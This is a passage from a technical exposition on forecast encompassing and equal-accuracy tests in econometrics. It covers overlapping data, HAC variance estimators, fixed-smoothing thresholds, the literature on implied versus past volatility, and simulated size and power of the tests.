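The contrast is larger with daily data. Suppose a researcher forecasts the next month (21 trading days) on each of 1,000 days. If Δ has a daily persistence of 0.98, those forecasts are worth about 55 independent ones, compared with 48 from sampling once a month. If Δ is an average over the past 21 days, they are worth about 71, which is about 50% more than monthly sampling gives.

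A researcher who samples every h-th forecast must choose an arbitrary starting point. At h = 4, forty quarterly forecasts contain four separate samples of 10. With a persistence of 0.9, the t-statistics from two samples that start a quarter apart typically differ by about half a unit, enough to move a result across the 5% threshold. With only 10 observations, the one-sided 5% threshold also rises from 1.64 to 1.83. Cifarelli (2004), in *Yes, implied volatilities are not informationally efficient*, adds that sparse sampling can miss short spells of market turbulence.

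A third approach, generalised least squares (GLS), uses the known pattern of correlation to turn the data into uncorrelated observations before estimating the weight. Harri and Brorsen (2009), in *The overlapping data problem*, complain that applied work with overlapping data often uses less efficient estimators. *Overlapping data and hedge funds* uses simulations to compare GLS with the more common Newey–West method, which corrects only the standard error of an ordinary regression. Newey–West gave considerably more variable estimates and had lower power, and its tests had the wrong size even with 1,000 observations.

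These advantages depend on the predictors being unrelated to the errors at every date, past and future, which is rarely true of forecasts. *How to deal with overlapping problem*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Estima, explains the difficulty. GLS mixes each observation with its neighbours. Today's forecast reflects today's news, which is also part of the error of yesterday's forecast. Mixing the two dates therefore creates a correlation between Δ and the error that was absent from the original regression, so the estimated weight is wrong even in a large sample. For encompassing tests, it is usually safer to keep all the forecasts and correct the standard error, with the non-overlapping samples as a check.

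### Does implied volatility encompass past volatility?

A long dispute in finance shows how hard it is to separate the effects of overlap from other causes. An option's price depends on how much traders expect the underlying asset to move before the option expires. Pricing formulas such as Black–Scholes take that volatility as an input, so a researcher can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that matches the observed price. This implied volatility is widely regarded as the market's forecast of realised volatility, the standard deviation of returns over the option's remaining life. The obvious rival forecast is the asset's recent volatility.

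Studies of the question usually run the Fair and Shiller regression with free weights:

realised volatility = a + b × implied volatility + c × past volatility + error.

Implied volatility encompasses past volatility if c is zero, and the reverse holds if b is zero. Since option traders can look up past volatility, c should be zero in an efficient market.

Canina and Figlewski (1993), in *The Informational Content of Implied Volatility*, studied options on the S&P 100 share index, then the most actively traded options contract in the United States. Their data ran from 1983 to 1987, ending before the October crash. Because they used daily observations, each forecast for the life of an option overlapped heavily with the next day's forecast, and they corrected their standard errors for this. They found that implied volatility had "virtually no correlation with future volatility" and did not incorporate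 the information in recent volatility. The finding held across subsamples with different maturities and strike prices (the price at which an option allows its owner to trade).

Christensen and Prabhala (1998), in *The relation between implied and realized volatility*, studied options on the same index from November 1983 to May 1995 and reached nearly the opposite result. Implied volatility outperformed past volatility and, in some specifications, encompassed it, whereas the earlier result was that past volatility encompassed implied volatility. They took one observation a month, on an option with about a month to run, so that no two forecasts overlapped. This gave them 139 monthly periods.

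Christensen and Prabhala attributed the difference to their longer sample and their non-overlapping data. Overlap did make the earlier evidence weaker than it looked. By the calculation above, four years of daily forecasts for a month ahead are equivalent to perhaps 55 independent observations. The subsamples by maturity and strike price did not add much confirmation either, because their forecasts all covered the same four years of the stock market.

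Overlap on its own mainly affects the standard error. It makes the estimate of b less precise without biasing it towards zero, although highly persistent series can add some bias in small samples. Canina and Figlewski based their conclusion on a correlation close to zero, which a different standard error would not change. Non-overlapping samples could make a weak relation look strong only by chance.

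Cifarelli's study is a useful check because it compared the methods on the same data. It covered options on sterling and German mark interest rates traded in London from 1993 to 1997. Implied volatility for the sterling contract had an autocorrelation of 0.96 after one day and 0.71 after 20 days, so the overlapping daily observations came from a very persistent series. Cifarelli first ran regressions on all the daily data with corrected standard errors. He then grouped the observations by the number of days left before expiry. Each group had one observation a quarter, so observations within a group did not overlap, and together the groups used every day in the sample.

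The two methods gave similar estimates, and under both, implied volatility was a better predictor than past volatility. Cifarelli still concluded that implied volatility did not contain all the available information. The sample covers a different market and only 20 quarters, but the results suggest that a researcher can use overlapping data and still find that implied volatility is a strong predictor.

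Another explanation is that implied volatility is measured with error, which Bandi and Perron (2003), in *Long memory and the relation between implied and realized volatility*, list among the main suspected causes in the literature. Quoted prices for an option and its index may come from slightly different times, and the pricing formula is only an approximation. Such errors give past volatility too much weight in the regression. Suppose the correct weights are 1 for true implied volatility and 0 for past volatility, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. If measured implied volatility contains independent noise with a variance of 0.2, the regression gives it a weight of 0.72 and gives past volatility 0.20. Neither a longer sample nor removing the overlap corrects this bias.

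The noise in implied volatility could be large. Chitkara and Jakhar (2015), in *Informational Content of Implied and Historical Volatility During Sub-Prime Crisis*, calculated implied volatilities for S&P 100 call options from 2007 to 2010. The average ranged from 0.19 for options far out of the money, which would pay nothing at the current index level, to 0.32 for those deepest in the money. All the options were on the same index over the same years, so expected volatility cannot explain all of the variation. However, Ederington and Guan (2002), in *Is implied volatility an informationally efficient and effective predictor of future volatility?*, found that measurement error made no significant difference to their results for options on the S&P 500, a broader index.

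Option prices also include a premium for the risk of volatile markets. Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2025) report that the VIX, an index of implied volatility, still overstates later volatility, with a slope of 0.83, whereas an unbiased forecast would have a slope of 1. A constant premium would shift only the intercept, but a premium that rises and falls with implied volatility pulls b away from 1. Past volatility can then get some weight because it helps correct the distortion.

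Bandi and Perron also objected that volatility is so persistent that the usual tests may be invalid even with monthly data. Keeping one observation a month removes the shocks that overlapping errors share, but not this persistence. Using 152 non-overlapping observations from 1988 to 2000, they estimated that implied and realised volatility moved one for one in the long run. They argued that the usual regression measures this long-run relation and provides little evidence on whether option prices are efficient forecasts month by month.

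The sample period probably explains more of the reversal than overlap does. Christensen and Prabhala found that implied volatility became a much better predictor after the 1987 crash. Their sample includes 89 months from January 1988 on, nearly two thirds of the total, while Canina and Figlewski's includes none. Christensen and Hansen (2002), in *New evidence on the implied-realized volatility relation*, confirmed Christensen and Prabhala's result with more recent data. They also found that put options, which gain value when the index falls, had predictive power, though less than calls. Ederington and Guan found that the results were quite sensitive to the forecasting horizon and to whether the data included the crash.

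Other studies of 1980s data agree more with Canina and Figlewski than with later work. Ionesco (2011), in *The performance of implied volatility in forecasting future volatility*, describes two that also favoured forecasts built from past returns, one on S&P 100 options from 1983 to 1989 and one on individual shares from 1982 to 1984. His own regressions used monthly, non-overlapping data from 2004 to 2010, with 82 observations each for the S&P 500 and the German DAX and 73 for the British FTSE 100. He concluded that implied volatility systematically subsumed the information in past volatility.

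Chitkara and Jakhar, in contrast, used daily option prices, as Canina and Figlewski had. Neither implied nor past volatility passed their test of an efficient forecast, but implied volatility was the better predictor. The ranking therefore changed with the period even though the data still overlapped. Their 26,058 option prices covered only 48 months, including the month Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the sample is much closer to 48 independent observations than to 26,058.

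## Robust standard errors in short samples

The example of 40 four-quarter forecasts assumed that the autocorrelations of d were known. In practice a researcher has to estimate them from the same 40 values of d, and the estimates are rough. When a true autocorrelation is zero, an estimate from 40 observations is typically off by about 0.16, and a test of four-quarter forecasts needs three such estimates. Econometricians call a standard error computed from these estimates a HAC standard error because it allows for heteroscedasticity (changing variance) and autocorrelation. It becomes less reliable as the horizon lengthens and the sample shrinks, so a test can reject a true null more often at one horizon than at another.

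### The rectangular estimator and its correction

Write d̄ for the sample mean of d, and γ̂j for the sample autocovariance at lag j:

γ̂j = (1/T) × Σ (d(t) − d̄)(d(t−j) − d̄), with the sum running from t = j + 1 to T.

At lag zero this is the sample variance, γ̂0. To estimate the long-run variance, Diebold and Mariano, like Hansen and Hodrick before them, counted the first h − 1 autocovariances in full and dropped the rest:

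ω̂² = γ̂0 + 2(γ̂1 + … + γ̂(h−1)).

The test statistic is √T × d̄ / ω̂. A kernel is a rule for weighting autocovariances, and this one is rectangular because its weight is 1 up to the cut-off and 0 after it.

On average ω̂² is too small, because the autocovariances use deviations from the sample mean, which always add up to zero. If a researcher included every lag up to T − 1, the estimate would equal the squared sum of the deviations divided by T, which is zero for any data. The sample autocorrelations at lags 1 to T − 1 therefore add up to exactly −½, even when every true autocorrelation is zero or positive. Each one is slightly too low on average, and the sum includes more of them at longer horizons.

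If d has no serial correlation, the average of ω̂² is the true value multiplied by

(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T.

In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the test statistic by the square root of [T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T]/T, where T is the number of forecasts and h is the horizon, and taking the threshold from a Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor under the square root is exact when d, the series whose mean is tested, is uncorrelated over time, and approximate otherwise. With 40 four-quarter forecasts, the factor is 0.83 and its square root is 0.912. A statistic of 1.80 becomes 1.64, and the one-sided 5% threshold rises from 1.64 to 1.68, so the result is no longer significant.

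Many researchers still use this procedure. *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*, by Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev, documents the usual R function for the test. The function includes the 1997 correction and uses the rectangular estimator by default. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies the same correction, with the cut-off at lag h − 1, to just over 200 forecasts from machine-learning models and from a Phillips curve, a standard model that predicts inflation from economic slack.

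### Negative variance estimates

The correction adjusts for the average error in ω̂², but an individual estimate can be much further off. Suppose that h = 3 and that the sample autocorrelations of d are −0.35 at lag 1 and −0.25 at lag 2. In units of γ̂0, the rectangular estimate is

1 + 2 × (−0.35 − 0.25) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

In a short sample, the estimated variance can be negative even though the true variance cannot, and the researcher then cannot compute the test statistic. Sample autocorrelations large enough to cause this are not unusual. With 16 uncorrelated observations, they typically vary by about 0.25 around a slightly negative average.

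Harvey and colleagues simulated how often this happens, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 forecasts and horizons of up to six periods. They drew 10,000 samples of normally distributed errors for each combination. The errors had no serial correlation, moderate correlation up to lag h − 1, or strong correlation based on US inflation forecasts. The table below covers encompassing tests in samples where forecast 1 encompassed forecast 2. Its third column applies the formula for the average of ω̂², and its last two come from the simulations.

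| T | h | Average of ω̂² as a share of the true value (no serial correlation) | Negative estimates, no serial correlation | Negative estimates, strong serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 31% | 27.5% | 17.7% |
| 8 | 6 | 9% | 42.4% | 36.0% |
| 16 | 4 | 61% | 12.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 6 | 43% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| 32 | 4 | 79% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 32 | 6 | 69% | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| 64 | 6 | 84% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

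Strong positive correlation makes negative estimates rarer because the autocovariances start from a higher level. These frequencies hardly changed when the optimal weight on forecast 2 was positive. In a separate experiment with the equal-accuracy test, they also hardly changed when the forecasts came from models estimated on 40 or 80 observations.

Published studies do use samples this short. Harvey and colleagues list four papers, published between 2008 and 2014, that ran such tests on fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more. Two others reported negative variance estimates, with 18 and 24 forecasts. Harvey and colleagues also simulated errors modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, which used quarterly data and had 29 forecasts at a horizon of 4 quarters, 25 at 8 quarters and 21 at 12 quarters. The encompassing test's variance estimate was negative in 0.8%,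 14.7% and 33.3% of the simulated samples respectively.

### The Bartlett kernel

In 1987 Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed an estimator that is never negative. It uses the Bartlett kernel, whose weights fall in a straight line:

ω̂² = γ̂0 + 2 × Σ (1 − j/M) γ̂j, with the sum running over lags j below M.

The bandwidth, M, determines how many autocovariances enter the estimate. Some authors and programs instead report the last lag included, M − 1, as the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 4 in one study may be 3 in another. With M = 3, the example's two autocovariances get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate is 1 − 2 × (0.233 + 0.083), or 0.37 instead of −0.2.

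The weights also shrink positive autocovariances, which matters when forecasts overlap. In the example of 40 four-quarter forecasts, a Bartlett estimate with M = 4 multiplies the three autocorrelations of d by 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Even if the researcher knows the autocorrelations exactly, the estimated long-run variance is 2.51 times the variance of d instead of 3.52 times. The standard error is then 16% too small, and a t-statistic that should be 1.33 is 1.58.

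### What researchers do with a negative estimate

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, reasoning that the true variance must be very small. The test statistic is then infinite, so a one-sided encompassing test rejects whenever d̄ is positive. A cautious researcher could instead count a negative estimate as a failure to reject. Researchers could also use the ordinary variance γ̂0 or switch to the Bartlett kernel, either only when the estimate is negative or always.

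Harvey and colleagues tested these remedies at a nominal 10% level. They also tried a periodogram estimator, which averages the slow movements in d and uses a t distribution with few degrees of freedom. Each entry in the table is the percentage of samples in which the encompassing test rejected a true null. Serial correlation is strong in the column for T = 16 and h = 6.

| Procedure | T = 16, h = 1 | T = 16, h = 6 | Inflation, T = 29, h = 4 | Inflation, T = 25, h = 8 | Inflation, T = 21, h = 12 |
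|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative estimate counts as zero | 10.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 23.9 |
| Negative estimate counts as a failure to reject | 10.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Negative estimate replaced with γ̂0 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Negative estimate replaced with Bartlett, M = h | 10.0 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Bartlett in every sample, M = h | 11.9 | 24.3 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
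| Periodogram estimator in every sample | 9.5 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 11.4 |

The first four procedures use the rectangular estimator with the 1997 correction whenever the estimate is positive. They agree at h = 1, where ω̂² is the sample variance and cannot be negative. At longer horizons, the treatment of negative estimates matters a great deal. For inflation three years ahead, a researcher who counts them as zero rejects a true null three times as often as one who counts them as failures to reject.

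The Bartlett estimator with a short bandwidth is always positive, but it has some of the worst results in the table. It misses part of the serial correlation, and its thresholds, taken from a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, do not account for the noise in the variance estimate. To separate these problems, Harvey and colleagues ran the equal-accuracy test with the periodogram estimator and the same thresholds as the Bartlett test. In the settings where the Bartlett test was worst, changing the estimator removed about half of the excess rejections, and the rest depended on the thresholds. The results were similar when the errors had fat tails.

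Software can hide such a switch of method. When the variance estimate is negative, some versions of the R code print a warning and use the one-period formula. A table of results for horizons one to eight may then correct for overlap in some rows but not in others, and a change in the result between two rows may only reflect the change of formula.

### Thresholds that allow for a noisy variance

A method Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed in 2010 shows why the threshold matters. The researcher splits the 40 quarters into five blocks of eight, averages d in each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the five averages. If the blocks are long compared with the overlap, the averages are nearly independent, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate autocovariances. But five averages give only a rough estimate of how much they vary, so the test uses the t distribution with four degrees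 of freedom, which raises the one-sided 5% threshold from 1.64 to 2.13.

A HAC estimate is also a rough estimate of a variance, although the usual normal threshold treats it as exact. The periodogram estimator makes the comparison precise. For j = 1, 2, …, m it measures how closely d follows a wave that completes j cycles over the sample:

a(j) = √(2/T) × Σ d(t) cos(2πjt/T), and b(j) is the same with a sine.

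The long-run variance describes slow movements in a series, which the slowest waves capture. Each a(j)² and b(j)² is a separate noisy estimate of the long-run variance, and the periodogram estimator averages these 2m estimates. Under the null, the test statistic then approximately follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

With T = 40 and m = 3, the waves last 40, 20 and about 13 quarters, and the one-sided threshold is 1.94. Using six waves instead of three gives 12 estimates to average and lowers the threshold to 1.78. But the extra waves are faster, and a positively autocorrelated series varies less at higher frequencies. In the example with a true ratio of 3.52, the estimate averages about 88% of the long-run variance with three waves and about 68% with six.

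The Bartlett kernel has the same trade-off in its bandwidth. Standard theory assumes that M becomes negligible compared with T as the sample grows, in which case the variance estimate settles on the true value and the threshold is the normal one. Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang (2005) instead kept the ratio b = M/T fixed. The variance estimate then stays random however long the sample is, and the test statistic follows a wider distribution that depends on b. Their formulas for the 5% thresholds are

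- one-sided: 1.6449 + 2.1859b + 0.3142b² − 0.3427b³,
- two-sided: 1.9600 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

The Kiefer–Vogelsang thresholds and the t thresholds for the periodogram are fixed-smoothing critical values. The Kiefer–Vogelsang thresholds also account for the downward bias from subtracting the sample mean, but not for the shrinkage of the autocovariances, which lessens as the bandwidth increases. The table shows both effects for 40 forecasts with the autocorrelations in the running example.

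| Bandwidth M | b | Share of the long-run variance left after the Bartlett weights | One-sided 5% threshold | Two-sided 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 71% | 1.87 | 2.26 |
| 9 | 0.225 | 87% | 2.15 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 94% | 2.77 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 1 | 97% | 3.80 | 4.81 |

A bandwidth of 40 almost removes the bias, but the test then needs a statistic of 3.80 to reject, so it will miss many real contributions. In *HAR Inference*, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) compromised by minimising a weighted sum of the squared excess of false rejections and the squared maximum loss of power, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Assuming a persistence of 0.7 in the series, this gave M = 1.3√T. For the cosine estimator, which is closely related to the periodogram but uses only cosine waves, the same approach gives 0.4T^(2/3) waves and a t distribution with that many degrees of freedom.

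For 200 observations, the textbook rule, 0.75T^(1/3), gives a bandwidth of 5, while the new rule gives 19. Lazarus and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations of a regression with that sample size, using a nominal 5% level.

| Persistence of the series | Textbook Bartlett, normal threshold | Bartlett with M = 1.3√T, fixed-smoothing threshold | Cosine estimator, t threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
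| 0.3 | 8.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 18.0% | 10.8% | 9.7% |

The new rules remove roughly half or more of the excess rejections, but at a persistence of 0.7, tests that use them still reject a true null about twice as often as they should. Rejection rates came closer to 5% when the researchers imposed the null while estimating the variance. In an encompassing test, this would mean estimating the variance from d itself instead of its deviations from d̄. The researchers did not recommend imposing the null, because it sometimes greatly reduced the test's power.

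All these methods assume that the autocorrelations of d die out fairly quickly, which *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists among the key assumptions of Diebold and Mariano's approach. If forecasters disagree about trend growth for a decade, 40 quarters contain only a few swings in d, and no bandwidth can make up for that.

Most simulations of fixed-smoothing thresholds concern tests of equal accuracy, but Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, studied the encompassing test. They used forecasts that give a probability for each of several ranges of the outcome. With 40 forecasts, normal thresholds and a bandwidth of 3, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null 4.6% of the time without serial correlation and 9.8% with the strongest correlation they tried. Raising the bandwidth to 40 while keeping normal thresholds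 increased the rate to about 20% at every level of correlation. Fixed-smoothing thresholds reduced it to 2.7–4.2% at a bandwidth of 6 and 3.1–4.3% at a bandwidth of 40, so the corrected test was slightly too cautious in their design.

### An example with 40 quarters

*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) presents an R package that runs many of these tests on the same data. The running example compares forecasts of US output growth from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that assumes no change in growth. The forecasts are for the current quarter and cover 2007 to 2016, so T = 40. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy, and a positive statistic favours the survey.

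| Test | Statistic | Two-sided 5% threshold | One-sided 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample variance, normal threshold | 2.79 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| Sample variance with the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | 1.68 |
| Bartlett, M = 4, normal threshold | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| Bartlett, M = 9, fixed-smoothing threshold | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.15 |
| Cosine estimator, 4 waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | 2.13 |
| Periodogram estimator, m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.94 |
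| Five block averages | 2.15 | 2.78 | 2.13 |

In two-sided tests, the first three methods reject equal accuracy and the other four do not. The two Bartlett statistics are almost the same, 2.24 and 2.26, so their verdicts differ only because their thresholds do. Even the statistic at M = 4 falls just below its fixed-smoothing threshold of 2.26. Shin and Schor conclude that size distortion may explain the rejections by the standard tests, and recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the two kinds of test disagree.

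However, some evidence in favour of the survey remains. The correction raises the Bartlett test's two-sided p-value from about 0.5% to between 5% and 10%. A researcher who had decided in advance to look only for an advantage of the survey would use the one-sided thresholds, and three of the four fixed-smoothing tests would then reject. Encompassing tests are usually one-sided. Studies of encompassing should therefore compare their statistics with the one-sided fixed-smoothing thresholds, since the two-sided ones would make the test too strict.

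The package also shows how the test result depends on the bandwidth. It fits a time-series model to the differences in squared errors, simulates new samples from the model to estimate the false rejections and lost power at each bandwidth, and marks the bandwidths at which the test rejects. In the example, the fixed-smoothing test rejects at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 but not at larger ones. For forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, it rejects at every bandwidth.

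### False rejections that grow with the horizon

Shin and Schor also simulated the size of each test at horizons of 1, 3 and 12 periods. One forecast was always zero, and the other was the average of the latest 25 to 175 observations. They chose the outcome's mean to make the two forecasts equally accurate, and drew 5,000 samples for each setting. The tests are for equal accuracy, but an encompassing test estimates the variance of its mean in the same way. The figures are rejection rates for a nominal 5% test with 75 forecasts.

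| Test | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, normal threshold | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Rectangular with the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, M = 4, normal threshold | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Bartlett, M = 12, normal threshold | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Bartlett, M = 12, fixed-smoothing threshold | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Cosine estimator | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

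The two rows with M = 12 use the same test statistic but different thresholds. With normal thresholds, the test is worse than with M = 4 at the short horizons, while with the fixed-smoothing threshold of 2.44 its size is close to 5% throughout. Increasing the bandwidth but keeping the 1.96 threshold can therefore make the test worse.

In this design the serial correlation of d runs well beyond lag h − 1. Shin and Schor also ran a second design in which it stops at that lag, as the rectangular estimator assumes. The test using that estimator still rejected 15.5% of the time at h = 12, because 75 observations are too few to estimate 11 autocovariances well. With only 25 forecasts in the first design, the rejection rate at h = 12 was about 35% with the rectangular estimator and 13% with the 1997 correction. With 1,000 forecasts, all the tests in the table rejected between 2% and 6% of the time.

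A poorly estimated correction, like an uncorrected overlap, can therefore change a result between horizons even when the forecasts have not changed. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate at both 1 and 12 periods, and a researcher tests them with the rectangular estimator and normal thresholds. If the two test results are independent, about 15% of samples will show a significant difference at 12 periods only, and about 4% will show one at 1 period only. The researcher will usually describe a difference at 12 periods only as an advantage that emerges at long horizons. With fixed-smoothing thresholds, each pattern appears in 4% to 5% of samples.

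The same thing can happen to encompassing tests. In the simulations based on euro-area inflation, the short-bandwidth Bartlett test rejected a true null in 16% of samples one year ahead and 23% three years ahead. Counting a negative variance as a failure to reject has the opposite effect, because a third of the three-year samples then automatically count as non-rejections. A researcher who uses that rule could wrongly conclude that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 only at long horizons.

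Comparing a long sample with its parts raises a similar problem. If a study tests 120 quarters and then each of the three decades within them, the standard test rejects too often mainly in the decades, where T is only 40. Some of the significant results for single decades will therefore be false rejections that the full sample would not have produced.

### Simpler methods for one-period forecasts

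When h = 1 and d has no serial correlation, the researcher doesn't need to estimate autocovariances and can run an ordinary t-test on d. In Harvey and colleagues' simulations, this encompassing test rejected a true null 10.0% of the time at a nominal 10% level with 8 forecasts, and 10.3% with 64. It also had more power than the periodogram test, so they recommend it for one-period forecasts.

That recommendation depends on d being uncorrelated, but in real forecasts d is often correlated even when the forecasts do not overlap. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, simulated one-period forecasts whose errors had a persistence of up to 0.8. At that persistence, a nominal 5% equal-accuracy test based on the sample variance rejected a true null 13% of the time with 120 forecasts, and more often with 40. Tests with fixed-smoothing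 thresholds had close to the correct size at every level of persistence, as did a bootstrap test, which gets its thresholds by resampling blocks of the data.

They found an extreme case in the survey's forecasts of current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016. The test statistic against a no-change benchmark was 2.83 with the sample variance and 1.81 with a Bartlett estimate at a bandwidth of 6. The difference in squared errors had an autocorrelation of 0.67 at one quarter and 0.30 at two. Most of this autocorrelation came from the benchmark, which kept making errors in the same direction while unemployment was rising or falling. The first two autocorrelations are enough to account for the drop in the statistic. With Bartlett weights of 5/6 and 4/6, they multiply the variance by about 2.5, which would reduce 2.83 to 1.79.

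A researcher with one-period forecasts can therefore start by checking the first few autocorrelations of d. If they are small, the ordinary t-test is the better choice. With 40 observations, though, a sample autocorrelation has to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from noise, and true autocorrelations of 0.25, 0.06 and 0.02 at the first three lags already make the naive standard error 23% too small. When a forecast is likely to repeat its errors, as a no-change benchmark does, a fixed-smoothing test is safer at every horizon, including the first.

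## Power: how often a real contribution is missed

Better thresholds stop a test from rejecting a true null too often, but they don't help it reject a false one. When forecast 2 deserves a positive weight, the test's chance of detecting that depends on the horizon and the number of forecasts. A researcher can therefore find that forecast 2 adds information one quarter ahead but not four, even though its weight λ is the same at both horizons.

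### The expected t-statistic

Start from the error regression, e1 = λΔ + ec. The standard error of an estimated slope is the standard deviation of the regression error, divided by the standard deviation of the predictor and by the square root of the number of independent observations. Dividing λ by this standard error gives

expected t = λ × (σΔ / σc) × √Teff,

where σΔ is the standard deviation of the forecast difference, σc that of the combined forecast's error, and Teff the effective sample size. The t-statistic from any one sample scatters around this value with a standard deviation of about one. A one-sided 5% test therefore rejects with a probability of about Φ(expected t − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

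A longer horizon can lower all three factors. λ falls if forecaster 2's information loses predictive value faster than forecaster 1's. The ratio σΔ/σc falls because the forecasts converge on the long-run mean while the errors grow. Teff falls because the errors overlap. The table below holds λ at 0.3 and varies the other two factors, using the variance factor of 3.52 from the earlier example of overlapping four-quarter forecasts.

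| | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| σΔ / σc | 1 | 0.6 |
| Forecasts (T) | 40 | 40 |
| Effective sample size | 40 | 11.4 |
| Expected t | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Power of a one-sided 5% test | 60% | 15% |
| Quarters needed for 80% power | 69 | about 670 |

The smaller forecast difference alone would cut the power from 60% to 31%, and the overlap alone would cut it to 26%. Power of 80%, a common target when researchers plan a study, requires an expected t-statistic of 2.49. That takes 17 years of data at the one-quarter horizon and nearly 170 years at the four-quarter horizon.

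If the tests at the two horizons were independent, 51% of samples would show a significant contribution at one quarter but not at four. In practice the errors at the two horizons share shocks, so the tests tend to agree, which lowers that share. It can't fall below 45%, however, because the four-quarter test rejects in only 15% of samples. The most likely finding is therefore that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 at four quarters but not at one, which is wrong in this example because forecast 2 contributes at both horizons.

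Results can also differ between periods when nothing has changed. If two researchers test the one-quarter forecasts on separate samples of 40 quarters, each test has 60% power, so the probability that only one rejects is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of these methods, makes the same calculation for two studies with 80% power and gets 32%. With 120 quarters of data, the one-quarter test has 95% power, but the chance that it rejects in each of the three decades separately is only 22%. In about four samples out of five, it therefore misses the contribution in at least one decade.

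### Power and the size of the gain

Power is also related to how much the combination improves on forecast 1. Since ec is uncorrelated with Δ, the expected squared error of forecast 1 is E[ec²] + λ²E[Δ²]. If g is the proportion by which this exceeds the combination's expected squared error, then g = (λσΔ/σc)², and the expected t is √(g × Teff).

| Extra expected squared error of forecast 1 (g) | Effective observations needed for 80% power |
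|---|---|
| 10% | 62 |
| 5% | 124 |
| 2% | 309 |
| 1% | 618 |

In the example, g is 9% at one quarter and 3.2% at four, so the contribution that the test usually misses at four quarters is also less useful. The earlier pair of forecasts with λ = 0.14 has a g of about 1.5% and would need about 430 independent observations. For the two forecasters who observe components with persistences of 0.9 and 0.5, the number needed rises from about 120 at one period to about 1,500 at two, before allowing for serial correlation.

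### Simulated power of encompassing tests

Harvey and colleagues measured power in the same simulations they used to count negative variance estimates. They reported size-adjusted power, so that rejecting too often does not raise a test's measured power. For each test, they found the threshold that rejects a true null exactly 10% of the time, then counted rejections of a false null at that threshold. They set the strength of forecast 2's contribution with a single number, k, and 1/k works out to λσΔ/σc. With 32 forecasts they used k = 3, which gives an expected t of 1.89 before any loss from overlap.

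| Horizon | No serial correlation, rectangular | No serial correlation, periodogram | Strong serial correlation, rectangular | Strong serial correlation, periodogram | Strong serial correlation, power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 64% | 69% | 64% | 73% |
| 2 | 68% | 66% | 56% | 53% | 60% |
| 4 | 62% | 65% | 39% | 40% | 44% |
| 6 | 58% | 66% | 33% | 35% | 37% |

The rectangular columns use the 1997 correction and count a negative variance estimate as a failure to reject. The last column applies the expected-t formula, with a variance factor calculated from the serial correlation in the simulated errors. This factor reaches 3.9 at six periods. The formula's results are a few points too high throughout because it treats the variance as known, but they follow the decline closely. Since k is the same at every horizon, overlap alone halves the power, without any fall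 in λ or Δ.

In the columns without serial correlation, the rectangular estimator also loses power. At a horizon of six it still estimates five autocovariances that are truly zero, and the added noise reduces its power from 69% to 58%. The periodogram estimator loses no power. In the simulations modelled on euro-area inflation forecasts three years ahead, with only 21 forecasts, the periodogram test had 58% power and the rectangular version 42%.

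Harvey and colleagues used a stronger contribution (a smaller k) in smaller samples to keep power similar, so these figures can't show how power depends on the number of forecasts. They set k at 1.25 for 8 forecasts and raised it to 4.5 for 64, and power at one period ahead is 65% with 8 forecasts and 68% with 64. With k fixed at 3, the formula gives power of about 37% with 8 forecasts and 92% with 64.

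Shin and Schor kept the forecasts the same and varied how many there were, though they tested for equal accuracy rather than encompassing. As in their size simulations, they compared a rolling average with a forecast of zero, but this time the average covered only 25 observations, which made it the less accurate of the two. Its expected squared error was about 3% larger at one period ahead. The figures are size-corrected rejection rates at the 5% level.

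| Test | T = 75: h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 | T = 1,000: h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | 9% | 8% | 7% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth | 13% | 10% | 7% | 81% | 75% | 63% |
| Cosine estimator | 12% | 9% | 6% | 81% | 76% | 63% |
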